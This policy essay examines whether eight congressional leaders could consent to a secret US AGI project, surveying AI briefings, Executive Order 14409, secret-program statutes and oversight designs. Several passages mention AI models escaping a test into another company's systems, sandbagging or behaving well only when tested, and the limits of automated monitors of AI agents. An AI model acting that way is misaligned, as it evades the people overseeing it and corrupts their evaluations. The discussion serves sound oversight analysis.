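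There are real examples of congressional leaks. In 1987 Patrick Leahy, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, let a reporter look at an unreleased draft of its report on the Iran affair, and he gave up his seat on the committee. In June 2002 the two intelligence committees heard in closed session about messages that the NSA had intercepted on the eve of the September 11 attacks, and CNN described the messages within a day. The Bush administration was furious, with some justification. But Leahy's draft was unclassified, and the 2002 leak followed a session for dozens of members and staff, so that leak is stronger evidence against Divoll's proposal than against Clark's.

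Officials leak too, and sometimes blame Congress for it. In July 1987, Oliver North, the White House aide who ran much of the Iran operation, told Congress that leaks by its members justified withholding information from them. One example he gave was the published details of how American jets had intercepted the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. *Newsweek*, which had published such details, then identified North as a source. In March 2025, three months before the first strikes on Iran, Trump's national security adviser accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group chat in which the defense secretary posted the timing of strikes on Yemen.

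Nobody has a reliable count of leaks from each branch, because investigators seldom catch leakers. The executive employs far more people with access to secrets, so it would probably leak more even if its employees were individually more careful. The relevant risk in briefing the eight is how much they add to the risk that already exists. More than 150 aircraft took part in the Venezuelan operation, so thousands of people must have known that something was coming.

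The eight have kept operational secrets when presidents trusted them. Some of them knew about bin Laden's compound well before the 2011 raid. In February 2026 officials reached seven of them on the eve of an attack that caught Iran's supreme leader in the opening hours of the war, and no report has blamed any of them for a leak. Two cases do not prove much, particularly since Trump had all but announced his intentions toward Iran, but they are better evidence about the eight than a general claim that Congress leaks.

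The objection is also strongest for the facts that leaders need least. Revealing a date, a landing site or an informant's name can get people killed. Before agreeing to anything, a leader would have to know the operation's purpose, the legal argument for it and why a general or a government lawyer opposes it, all of which are much less dangerous to share.

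## What Congress has been told about frontier AI, and which law would apply

By May 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who runs the National Security Agency, had briefed Tom Cotton and Mark Warner on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Cotton and Warner lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, so they are two of the eight. Warner confirmed the briefing to Politico but did not describe it, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. No public report describes a briefing on AI for all eight leaders together. One may still have taken place, since the first surveillance briefings stayed secret for four years, but no official appears to have claimed that the eight agreed to anything about AI.

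### Companies, agencies and critics

Most briefings on frontier models, those among the most capable in existence, have reached people outside the Gang of Eight. On 11 July 2023 officials gave the whole Senate its first classified briefing on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, arranged it, and the speakers included Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence. Schumer thought the subject was too important for only a few leaders to hear about, but he was not sharing a secret program, which would have been much harder.

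By 2026 the companies were giving many of the briefings themselves. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that in April the two companies held separate classified sessions for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Members of the Homeland Security Committee had also recently seen how models stripped of their safeguards could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterward that Congress was "light years behind".

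In May, Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos live for the same committee's members. Members asked about safeguards, keeping advanced chips from China, and Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk. An obvious weakness of these briefings was that the companies were describing their own products, and one was in a legal fight with a large potential customer. But members had staff with them and could compare one company's account with a rival's, two advantages Jay Rockefeller lacked when he wrote to Dick Cheney in 2003.

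Senators also arranged to hear from critics of the industry. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bernie Sanders would hold an hour-long bipartisan briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated how OpenAI's models broke out of a test that summer and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The event was private but not billed as classified, so senators could presumably discuss it with their staff afterwards.

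In November, officials from the FBI, the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence briefed staff of both intelligence committees about a former executive at a Singaporean cloud company that had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher 2026) reports that the officials left out the most sensitive information and a classified memo, and that the staff asked for a copy of the memo. This counterintelligence briefing had little to do with frontier models, but it shows that committee staff can notice a missing document and ask for it, which a leader without notes or aides usually can't do.

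In these sessions Congress learned a fair amount about what AI models can do, but it seems to have learned much less about how the government plans to use them.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for AI developers. The benchmarking process was to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access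 for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

A company that has trained a model capable of breaking into hospital networks can bring it to the government. The NSA's director can designate the model, and officials can test it for up to a month before selected hospitals or banks get it to check their own defenses. The company can also decline to take part.

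The order requires no report to Congress at any stage. It directs officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might be told how its model scored, while the intelligence committees have to request the results.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) identified several gaps in the order. The order left "covered frontier model" undefined, and a voluntary review would miss any major developer that did not take part. The order also relies on existing appropriations to fund new work, including a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for. In 1944 Henry Stimson had to go to congressional leaders because the atomic bomb needed more money than he could quietly find. Private companies now pay to build frontier models, so an administration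 can greatly influence them without asking Congress for much money.

The administration discussed the finished framework with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials do not plan to publish it. According to the accounts Nolan collected, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, companies would hold a model in a secure environment, with limits on their own employees' access.

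The administration's stated reasons explain why the framework is voluntary better than they explain why it is secret. The administration argues in the order that advanced AI raises security problems that agencies must handle together, but that "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle the industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise emphasizes cyber defense, critical infrastructure and American leadership. Nolan's account gives no official reason for keeping the framework private.

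There is a good case for classifying the tests themselves, because a realistic test of hacking ability may describe weaknesses in real systems, and it is easier to train a model to pass a test that has been published. It is harder to see what an adversary would gain from knowing who decides, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill to put this oversight in civilian hands, said it belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a public rulebook does not work if only the companies have read it.

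### Five senators ask who decides

The day before the White House meeting, Warner and four other Democratic senators had put many of the same questions to the administration in a letter dated 3 August (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The letter responded mainly to events in June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control powers to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department negotiated with the company in private for 18 days before lifting the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with officials.

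The senators accepted that the government might have been responding to real dangers, but they complained that the standards were opaque and that officials were improvising case by case (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They wrote that when the executive uses power delegated by Congress, as it does with export controls, it must keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures". They asked which officials make these decisions and on what legal authority, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how officials record the changes they ask companies to make. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

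Much of the letter is about competition with China, and the senators were partly speaking for customers who want predictable access to American models. But Warner, who signed it, was one of the two members of the eight whom Rudd had briefed. Less than three months after that briefing, he was asking in public which agencies were in charge. He may have known some of the answers and wanted them on the record. Either way, the administration could not reasonably treat the briefing as Warner's agreement to what the Commerce Department did in June.

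### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in a technology that Trump said many consider "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

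Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The Associated Press story mentions no role for Congress, and no public report describes what the administration has told members about the task force's work. The previous week, House Speaker Mike Johnson had stood beside Trump and several AI executives at a White House press event. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) summarized his message as a pledge of "steady hands" but no legislation.

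There is no evidence that the task force runs a secret program, and a president planning one would be unlikely to announce the task force on social media. But the choice of Clayton makes it less clear what Congress is entitled to know. As director of national intelligence, he must keep the intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that his new job covers broad domestic technology and economic policy. The duty to inform the committees does not obviously apply to that work. If a committee asked about the task force, he could answer that he was acting as a presidential adviser, and presidents have often refused to let their advisers testify.

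The job also goes beyond the role Clayton described at his confirmation hearing in July. He compared his office to a corporate board and said it should avoid operational responsibilities, according to MeriTalk. In written answers that the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) published, he said the president decides on covert action, the CIA carries it out, and the director advises and oversees. Senators who confirmed him on that understanding have good reason to ask which of his two jobs he is doing at a given time.

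### A select committee on AI

In September, after current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, privately pitched the idea to his party's leaders. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found wide support for it, though some members resented it because they feared losing jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it if Democrats won the House. They have since won both chambers.

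A joint select committee would need more than members from both chambers to match the power of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, because select committees often only study a subject and recommend laws for other committees to write. Solender also quotes a senior Democrat who liked the idea because the new panel could learn about AI "for me", sparing that member's own staff the work. That would be efficient, but other members could find the panel as hard to challenge as the atomic energy committee was.

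### Which law would cover a secret program

If a president secretly ordered the government to train a model more capable than any company's, whom the president had to tell would depend on the program's purpose and on which agency ran it. No general statute sets disclosure rules for secret AI programs.

A lawyer would probably first ask whether the program was covert action. It plainly would be if the CIA used the model to spread fabricated news and bring down a foreign government while hiding the American role. Secretly sabotaging a rival country's data centers would usually be covert action too, unless it counted as traditional military activity. For covert action, the president would need a finding and could limit notice to the Gang of Eight in extraordinary circumstances. Training the model would not normally qualify, because training alone does not influence conditions abroad. The president's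 lawyers might reply that the aim of training was to shift the global balance of power, but by that reasoning every secret weapon would be a covert action from the start of its design.

If the program was not covert action, it might still be an intelligence activity. An NSA project to train a model that breaks foreign codes or sorts intercepted messages would surely be one. The president, under 50 U.S.C. 3091, and the director of national intelligence and agency heads, under section 3092, would then have the ordinary duty to keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Neither section lets officials tell only the Gang of Eight. A general-purpose model would be a harder case because the law does not fully define "intelligence activities", but an agency head who denied that the duty applied would have to explain why a spy agency was building a model unrelated to intelligence.

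Intelligence agencies often place their most sensitive work in controlled access programs, which restrict who may know about it even among people with clearances. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, an agency head must notify the appropriate committees and "congressional leadership" before setting one up. The Code defines this leadership as the four party leaders, who make up half of the Gang of Eight. The director must also brief the committees and those leaders on every such program at least twice a year. This rule is much firmer than the custom of briefing only the Gang of Four.

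The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as Cotton introduced it in May, would go further on AI. It would require a classified report every 180 days on any novel use of AI that an intelligence agency was considering for the coming year. The report would cover risks, safeguards and testing, and would go to both full intelligence committees. The requirement would not cover a program run entirely outside the intelligence agencies.

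The Defense Department might seem a more natural place for a very large technical project. It can protect one as a special access program, which has tighter restrictions than ordinary classified work. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the department must report on these programs to the defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber, and the appropriations subcommittees on defense). It may not start a program until 30 days after notifying them.

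The secretary of defense can decide, case by case, that putting certain information in a report would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information, and the reasons for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. People call these "waived" programs. At most 12 members would receive the withheld details, and none of them need belong to the Gang of Eight. The waiver covers the contents of reports but not the notice and the 30-day wait. On the face of the law, the full committees should therefore still learn that a waived program is about to begin, though they might learn little else.

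The department also protects some secrets with lighter restrictions known as alternative compensatory control measures. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* applies much the same rules to them, but in a grave case the secretary can start a program first and notify the committees within 10 days. Since 2021 the section has also barred the secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to any classified program within their jurisdiction. The committees could cite this against an aggressive use of waivers, although the secretary would point out that Congress kept the waiver power.

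For certain secret programs at some agencies, the U.S. Code requires notice to congressional leadership and a 30-day wait, and bars the agency from spending money until its head has briefed those leaders. The National Nuclear Security Administration oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have some of the government's largest computers. Its special access programs follow similar rules, except that its head can also waive the 30-day wait.

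| Kind of program | Who must hear of it | Required wait | Smallest audience beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | None | The eight, or nobody if the president gives no prior notice |
| Other intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | None | Not stated; by custom, sometimes the Gang of Four |
| Defense special access program | The defense committees | 30 days | Up to 12 committee leaders for withheld details |
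| Nuclear weapons laboratory special access program | The defense committees | 30 days, unless waived | The same committee leaders |
| Certain secret programs at other agencies | Congressional leadership | 30 days, and a briefing before any spending | The same leaders |
| A company's model under Executive Order 14409 | Nobody in Congress | None | Nobody |

Only the covert action rule names the eight as a group, and it is the rule least likely to apply to building a model. An official who briefed only the eight on a secret defense AI program would have told the wrong people, because the law requires notice to the defense committees. The 30-day wait also gives those committees a fixed period to object before the program starts, which the eight do not have. The committees cannot veto the program, but they write the Pentagon's budget and the annual bill that authorizes its programs, so the secretary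 would be unwise to ignore them.

A large project might fall under several of these laws at once. For example, a weapons laboratory could train the model on chips that the Pentagon paid for while the NSA guarded it against spies. The members who oversee each agency might hear only about that agency's part, and nobody in Congress would necessarily see the whole project. A select committee could put the parts together, but only if Congress gave it access to both intelligence and defense programs.

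None of the secret-program laws clearly applies if a private company trains the model and the government only tests it, restricts its release or privately asks for changes. Members of Congress would then have to rely on hearings, subpoenas and the budget, or on the company to tell them. In March, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) released letters in which senators asked AI companies what responsibility they would have to notify Congress if the Defense Department used their products unlawfully. Congress should not count on a company to report its own customer.

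## Could eight members consent to a secret national AGI project?

So far, companies have built the most capable AI models, and the government has tested and restricted them. Some people think the government should build AGI itself, or at least take command of those who do. None of the best-known plans relies on the Gang of Eight, but most include so little about Congress that a president could follow them and brief only those eight members.

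### What the proposals offer Congress

In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and the leading companies to merge more or less willingly, perhaps under contracts like Boeing's with the Defense Department. He expects this partly because he doubts that private companies can stop China from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that let whoever has them run a copy. He also thinks that no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), because at first it will be the most powerful weapon in existence.

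Aschenbrenner thinks Congress will probably have to take part, to appropriate trillions of dollars and to provide checks and balances. In a note he suggests that the project's key officials should need Senate confirmation because, he says, Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. Seven congressional leaders did know from 1944, and this is a more worrying precedent for his purposes because they helped hide the project from everyone else. He also asks how the checks and balances would work, and says hardly anyone has tried to find out.

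Congress received a more official proposal in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it, put AGI first among the recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give orders for the project's supplies a "DX rating", which puts them ahead of other customers' orders. Commissioners were still making the case the following February in an interview with Axios, *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

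The AGI recommendation contains nothing about oversight. Yet in the same list, the commissioners asked Congress to require the Commerce Department to report to the relevant committees within 30 days whenever it licenses exports to a company on its restricted list. Under these recommendations, Congress would have a firmer right to learn about an export license for one Chinese company than about the AGI project's progress. Multiyear contracts would also weaken Congress's control over funding, since ending the project early would mean breaking them.

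In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, argued for copying the Apollo moon program instead of the Manhattan Project. They point out that each program cost about 0.4% of national output a year, or some $100 billion today, but that civilians ran Apollo in public. They argue that a secret, centralized AGI effort would concentrate power and make people suspicious of AI. They want some of the money to go to uses such as health care and education, and some to research on safety and on protecting expensive models from theft.

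They give Congress no specific role either, though every member could at least ask about a public program. But if researchers on an Apollo-style project trained a model that could break into any bank, officials would surely classify that part of the project, and would then have to decide whom in Congress to tell.

### One project and three decisions

Suppose that in March 2027 a president secretly orders the Defense Department to bring the researchers and chips of two AI companies together at a guarded site. The law would probably require notice to the defense committees, but the president briefs only the eight and treats them as speaking for Congress. The table shows what happens over the next 15 months.

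| | Starting, March 2027 | Handing over the research, October 2027 | Deploying, June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials want | To build AGI before China does | To let AI systems choose and run most experiments while people check a sample | To use the finished system against foreign data centers and inside the federal government |
| What the eight hear | The purpose, the first year's cost and an estimate that China is a year behind | A month later, that research is ahead of schedule and monitoring is working | What the system can do, and that China may have its own within months |
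| Whom they can ask | The officials in the room | The officials in the room | The officials in the room |
| What a refusal would do | Delay the project, if it needs new money | Little, since the change has already happened | Perhaps delay one use of the system |

The eight are best placed to consent in March. Officials can tell them most of the relevant facts because nobody has built anything yet. Later review would also still be useful, since the researchers could go home and the companies could take back their chips. The hardest claim to check is the estimate of China's progress, which comes from people who want to build. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven their work.

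The effect of a refusal in March would depend on who pays for the project. If the first year costs $100 billion and the Pentagon needs a new appropriation, the eight have the kind of influence that congressional leaders had over Henry Stimson in 1944, and probably more, because $100 billion is hard to hide behind a phrase like "expediting production". If the companies pay in return for protection and later contracts, officials can carry on without the eight. The leaders lack a mandate in either case, because Congress has authorized them to hear about covert action abroad but has never voted on whether the government should build AGI. The only record is the one officials choose to keep. The eight could at most agree, on their own behalf, to help with the money.

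The October decision changes what the eight agreed to in March, if they agreed to anything. Accepting a secret project run by a few hundred vetted Americans does not mean accepting one in which AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors. Yet the decision may not look like one that concerns Congress, since it could happen gradually in a laboratory, as researchers hand over one kind of experiment after another, without any official having to sign anything. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the change as needing separate approval and a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the research, because people have to keep up with it. If AI made development 30 times as fast, reviewers might need to put in 30 times as many hours.

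If the eight pressed officials on what "monitoring is working" means, they might hear figures like those Anthropic has published. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in August 2026 the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them as dangerous. A leader who hears "0.002%" may be reassured, but that is more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month, which sounds much worse, although many of them may have been false alarms. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and sent around 50 of them to people. An engineer would want to know what was in the rest, but the eight have no engineer with them. In November they would also be asking about a practice that was already a month old.

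Gonzales's notes were unreliable because he had an interest in what they showed. The record of this second decision would be of a new kind, because the AI systems that people are supposed to supervise might produce much of the evidence about how well the supervision works. The evidence could still be true, but somebody outside the project would have to test it.

In June 2028 the project has succeeded, and the president wants to use the system to secretly disable a rival's data centers and, at home, to draft regulations, assess threats and advise on the budget. The first use would usually be covert action, so the law might let the president tell the eight instead of the committees. It is the only one of the project's decisions that Congress had in mind when it provided for briefing the eight. No law makes the eight a substitute for anyone else when the system is used at home.

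A refusal in June would also accomplish less than one in March. The president would still have the system, the companies would have reorganized around it, and the eight would be asking officials not to use something they had spent 15 months building. If the leaders objected only to the foreign attack, the president could drop the attack and go ahead at home. Later review would depend on whether the effects could still be undone, and the people judging that might be getting their advice from the system.

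### What 180 days would miss

If the project counted as covert action, the president would have to give the eight members new reasons for limiting access every 180 days. AI development can now change a lot in that time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If a secret project had followed the same course, a president who gave reasons in mid-February, when AI led almost none of its research, would not have had to give new ones until mid-August, when AI led about a quarter.

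The estimate has weaknesses. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while people supervised, and IT之家 reports that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each kind. The share may also make the change look more sudden than it was. Claude was already at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks from collaborating to leading at about the same time.

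Measures without such a line still show rapid change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of task that AI can reliably finish alone has been doubling about every four months, down from seven. At that rate it almost triples in 180 days, compared with growth of about 80% at the older rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar acceleration in a broader index, on which the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. If Aschenbrenner is right that automated research could fit a decade's advances into a year, one 180-day period could contain about five years' worth.

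Congress could shorten the period, but this would be only a partial fix. The president's new statement has to explain why access should stay limited, but it need not describe what has happened in the program. To learn that, the eight would depend on the separate duty to report significant changes. A gradual rise in the share of research that AI does might not count as significant under the law's tests, since it need not endanger anyone, require wider authority or cost more. Officials could therefore conclude in good faith that they had nothing to report, even if the project had changed greatly over six months.

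### Spies, speed and elected leaders

To decide whether the project should exist, members of Congress need to know its purpose, who commands it, how it could go wrong and who can stop it. A defender of telling only the eight would probably start with espionage, because each additional person who knows about the project gives a foreign service another target. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a working model, without the construction that stolen bomb plans would still require. But members don't need the weights, or the algorithms behind them, to make their decision.

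Briefing only a few members would also not reduce some of the most serious risks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built from today's supply chain could install Chinese sabotage or surveillance devices in its own data centers, and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. A committee that knew this could at least fund the move.

A better argument for hiding the project's existence is that China might respond to the news by racing harder or attacking the site. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks planners should prepare for threats of military action, up to nuclear strikes, if an adversary becomes convinced that the project is close to giving the United States a decisive advantage. But a project of this size would be hard to hide from a capable intelligence service, because hundreds of well-known researchers would stop publishing and one site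 would start drawing enormous amounts of power. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes monitoring China's AI effort through the electricity its data centers use. China could presumably do the same to the United States, so it might well learn of the project before American voters do.

The next argument is speed. Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the situation changes every week, and officials must decide whether to delay a training run by three months over an ambiguous safety result while a rival catches up. Neither a committee of 20 nor the eight could manage that project from day to day, and nobody is asking the eight to. But the decision to start takes months of preparation, which is enough time for a closed hearing or a vote. The need for fast decisions later is a reason to settle the rules in advance, since nobody will have time to argue about them in a crisis.

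A few unelected executives at AI companies now decide when to train a more capable model, while the eight have at least won elections. This is a serious point for people who worry about private power, and Aschenbrenner compares a company's control of superintelligence to a chief executive's having the nuclear arsenal. But the president would command a government project, and the eight would only hear about it. The companies also work under laws that anyone can read, and their employees can leave and criticize them. Anthropic published its automation figures and says it will let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company. A secret national project would probably end that kind of publication, and the eight would not be allowed to tell the public what they learned.

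Finally, a defender can fairly say that telling eight people is better than telling none, and a leader who refused to attend would be making a mistake. One informed member can ask an awkward question, as Jane Harman did about the CIA's tapes. But this only justifies giving notice, and officials have repeatedly claimed afterwards that members they notified had agreed. A leader briefed on an AGI project would therefore be wise to write to the president the same day, saying that listening was not consent and listing the unanswered questions.

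### Effects at home, and decisions that cannot be undone

Congress wrote the covert action law for operations that it expected to have their effects abroad. The U.S. Code forbids covert action intended to influence American "political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". An AGI project would not break that rule unless its builders intended such influence. But if the project succeeded, its AI could do much of the work that Americans now do for a living and give whoever controlled it a great advantage over everyone else in the country. The eight members would be consenting to this on behalf of people who did not know about the project.

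Every large defense program changes life at home. The Manhattan Project took over land, moved families and created an industry, which is one reason Congress replaced the wartime arrangement with a public law within a year of the war's end. But the wartime secrecy was narrower. Americans knew that their country was at war and that the Army was building weapons, even if they didn't know about this one. If the government secretly built a system able to replace most of them at work, they would have no comparable general knowledge of what it was doing.

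Some of the harm might also be permanent. A failed raid can kill many people, but Congress can hold hearings and forbid the next one. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that nobody can take back stolen weights, and that losing control of AI more powerful than ourselves would be irreversible. This matters for the sixth condition of consent, because a review is much less useful if nobody can act on its findings. The usual excuse for limited consent beforehand, that the full committees can correct mistakes later, would not apply.

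Holding back may be irreversible too. If China built superintelligence first and used it to dominate other countries, Americans could not go back and start their project earlier. A president might reasonably think that risk worse. But the possibility of catastrophe either way is a reason to have people with real authority decide, and the eight members briefed have no veto. The government also need not settle everything at the beginning, because it can start a project and stop before the training run that worries people most.

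An AGI project also has no obvious end. The wartime bomb project could end when the enemy was defeated or the weapon worked. But a model that matches people at every task would be a reason to build one that surpasses them, and each advance would make the secret more valuable. The USCC's definition covers both, describing systems "as good as or better than" people and adding that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Leaders who agreed in 2027 to a system that matches people might find that officials thought they had agreed to one that surpasses them. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish once the initial danger has passed, but whoever runs the project would decide when it had passed, much as Reagan's lawyers left him to decide when he could safely tell Congress about the Iran arms sales. Congress could deal with this more easily than with the other problems,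 by giving the project an expiry date and making the president ask for more time.

Members of Congress often vote on technical subjects they have not mastered, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did so with a physicist's help. But experts on frontier AI disagree with one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up research there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

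Models may also deliberately do badly on tests, or behave well only when they recognize a test. Officials could then report the results honestly and still leave the eight members wrong about the system. In the surveillance and interrogation cases, by contrast, a candid briefer might have given members an accurate picture. An expert could not remove the uncertainty about an AGI system, but could tell a leader how large it was, and the leader could then decide whether it was a reason to wait.

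### Designs that would change the answer

Kathleen Clark's proposal to give briefed members a cleared lawyer would help, but overseeing an AGI project would also require engineers, who would need more access than a briefing provides. Anthropic plans to give its outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Congress could ask for the same access for a few cleared specialists, who would work on site for the committees and run their own tests. It might struggle to find them. Hastings-Woodhouse expects many company researchers to be working for the project already, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

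METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests how such people might report to colleagues who lack access. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR kept the right to say so, and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Specialists working for the eight could likewise tell the full committees that they thought the project was unsafe, or that they could not judge its safety, without giving technical reasons. This would tell the other members far more than the general description they get under the covert action law.

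Congress could keep its own record of these briefings with very little effort. On the day of each briefing, the officials and the leaders could sign a short statement of what the officials said and asked for, and how each leader answered. A leader who disagreed could add a page. The committees would keep the statement in their own secure rooms, and the full committees could open it if the program later became known. This would have prevented most of the argument over what Nancy Pelosi heard in 2002. It might also make the leaders more careful, since they could no longer agree to a program in private and then act surprised when it became public.

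Advice and a record would greatly improve the consultation, but the president could still ignore the result. *Chadha* probably rules out a legally binding veto for the eight, but Congress could give them a weaker check by funding the project in stages. An appropriation might cover construction and early research but forbid spending on a larger training run, or on letting AI systems lead most of the research, until Congress passed another law. The eight and their specialists would advise the rest of Congress before that vote. Congress already handles the intelligence budget similarly, with a public bill and a classified annex that members can arrange to read, so 535 people can vote on a secret program without hearing its details on the floor.

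Staged funding works only if the project needs government money. If the companies were paying, Congress would have to forbid the next stage without a vote to allow it. Congress would also have to reject the multiyear contracting authority that the USCC recommended, or let the government cancel the contracts cheaply.

Notifying more members of Congress when a model reaches certain capabilities would deal with the calendar problem. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities or the project's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set amount. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every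 sixfold increase. The reports would go to the project's board, its audit and risk teams, and selected executive officials. Congress could add the full intelligence and defense committees to the recipients.

A trigger could also be tied directly to automation. If the law required notice when AI systems led 10%, 25% and 50% of the research, a project that developed as Anthropic did would have sent two notices between February and August 2026. But the people running the project would do the measuring, and could define "led" so that the figure stayed at 24%. The committees' specialists would therefore need to check the measurement, and the quarterly report would remain as a backstop. Congress would know when to review the project again, but the funding law would still have to specify what happened next.

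Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority over the project, including the power to pause it. The teams building a model would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going further is safe. They would have to do this before the main training run, after it, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it more access or computing power. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If they could not make the case, the project would have to wait, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that this would probably delay AGI.

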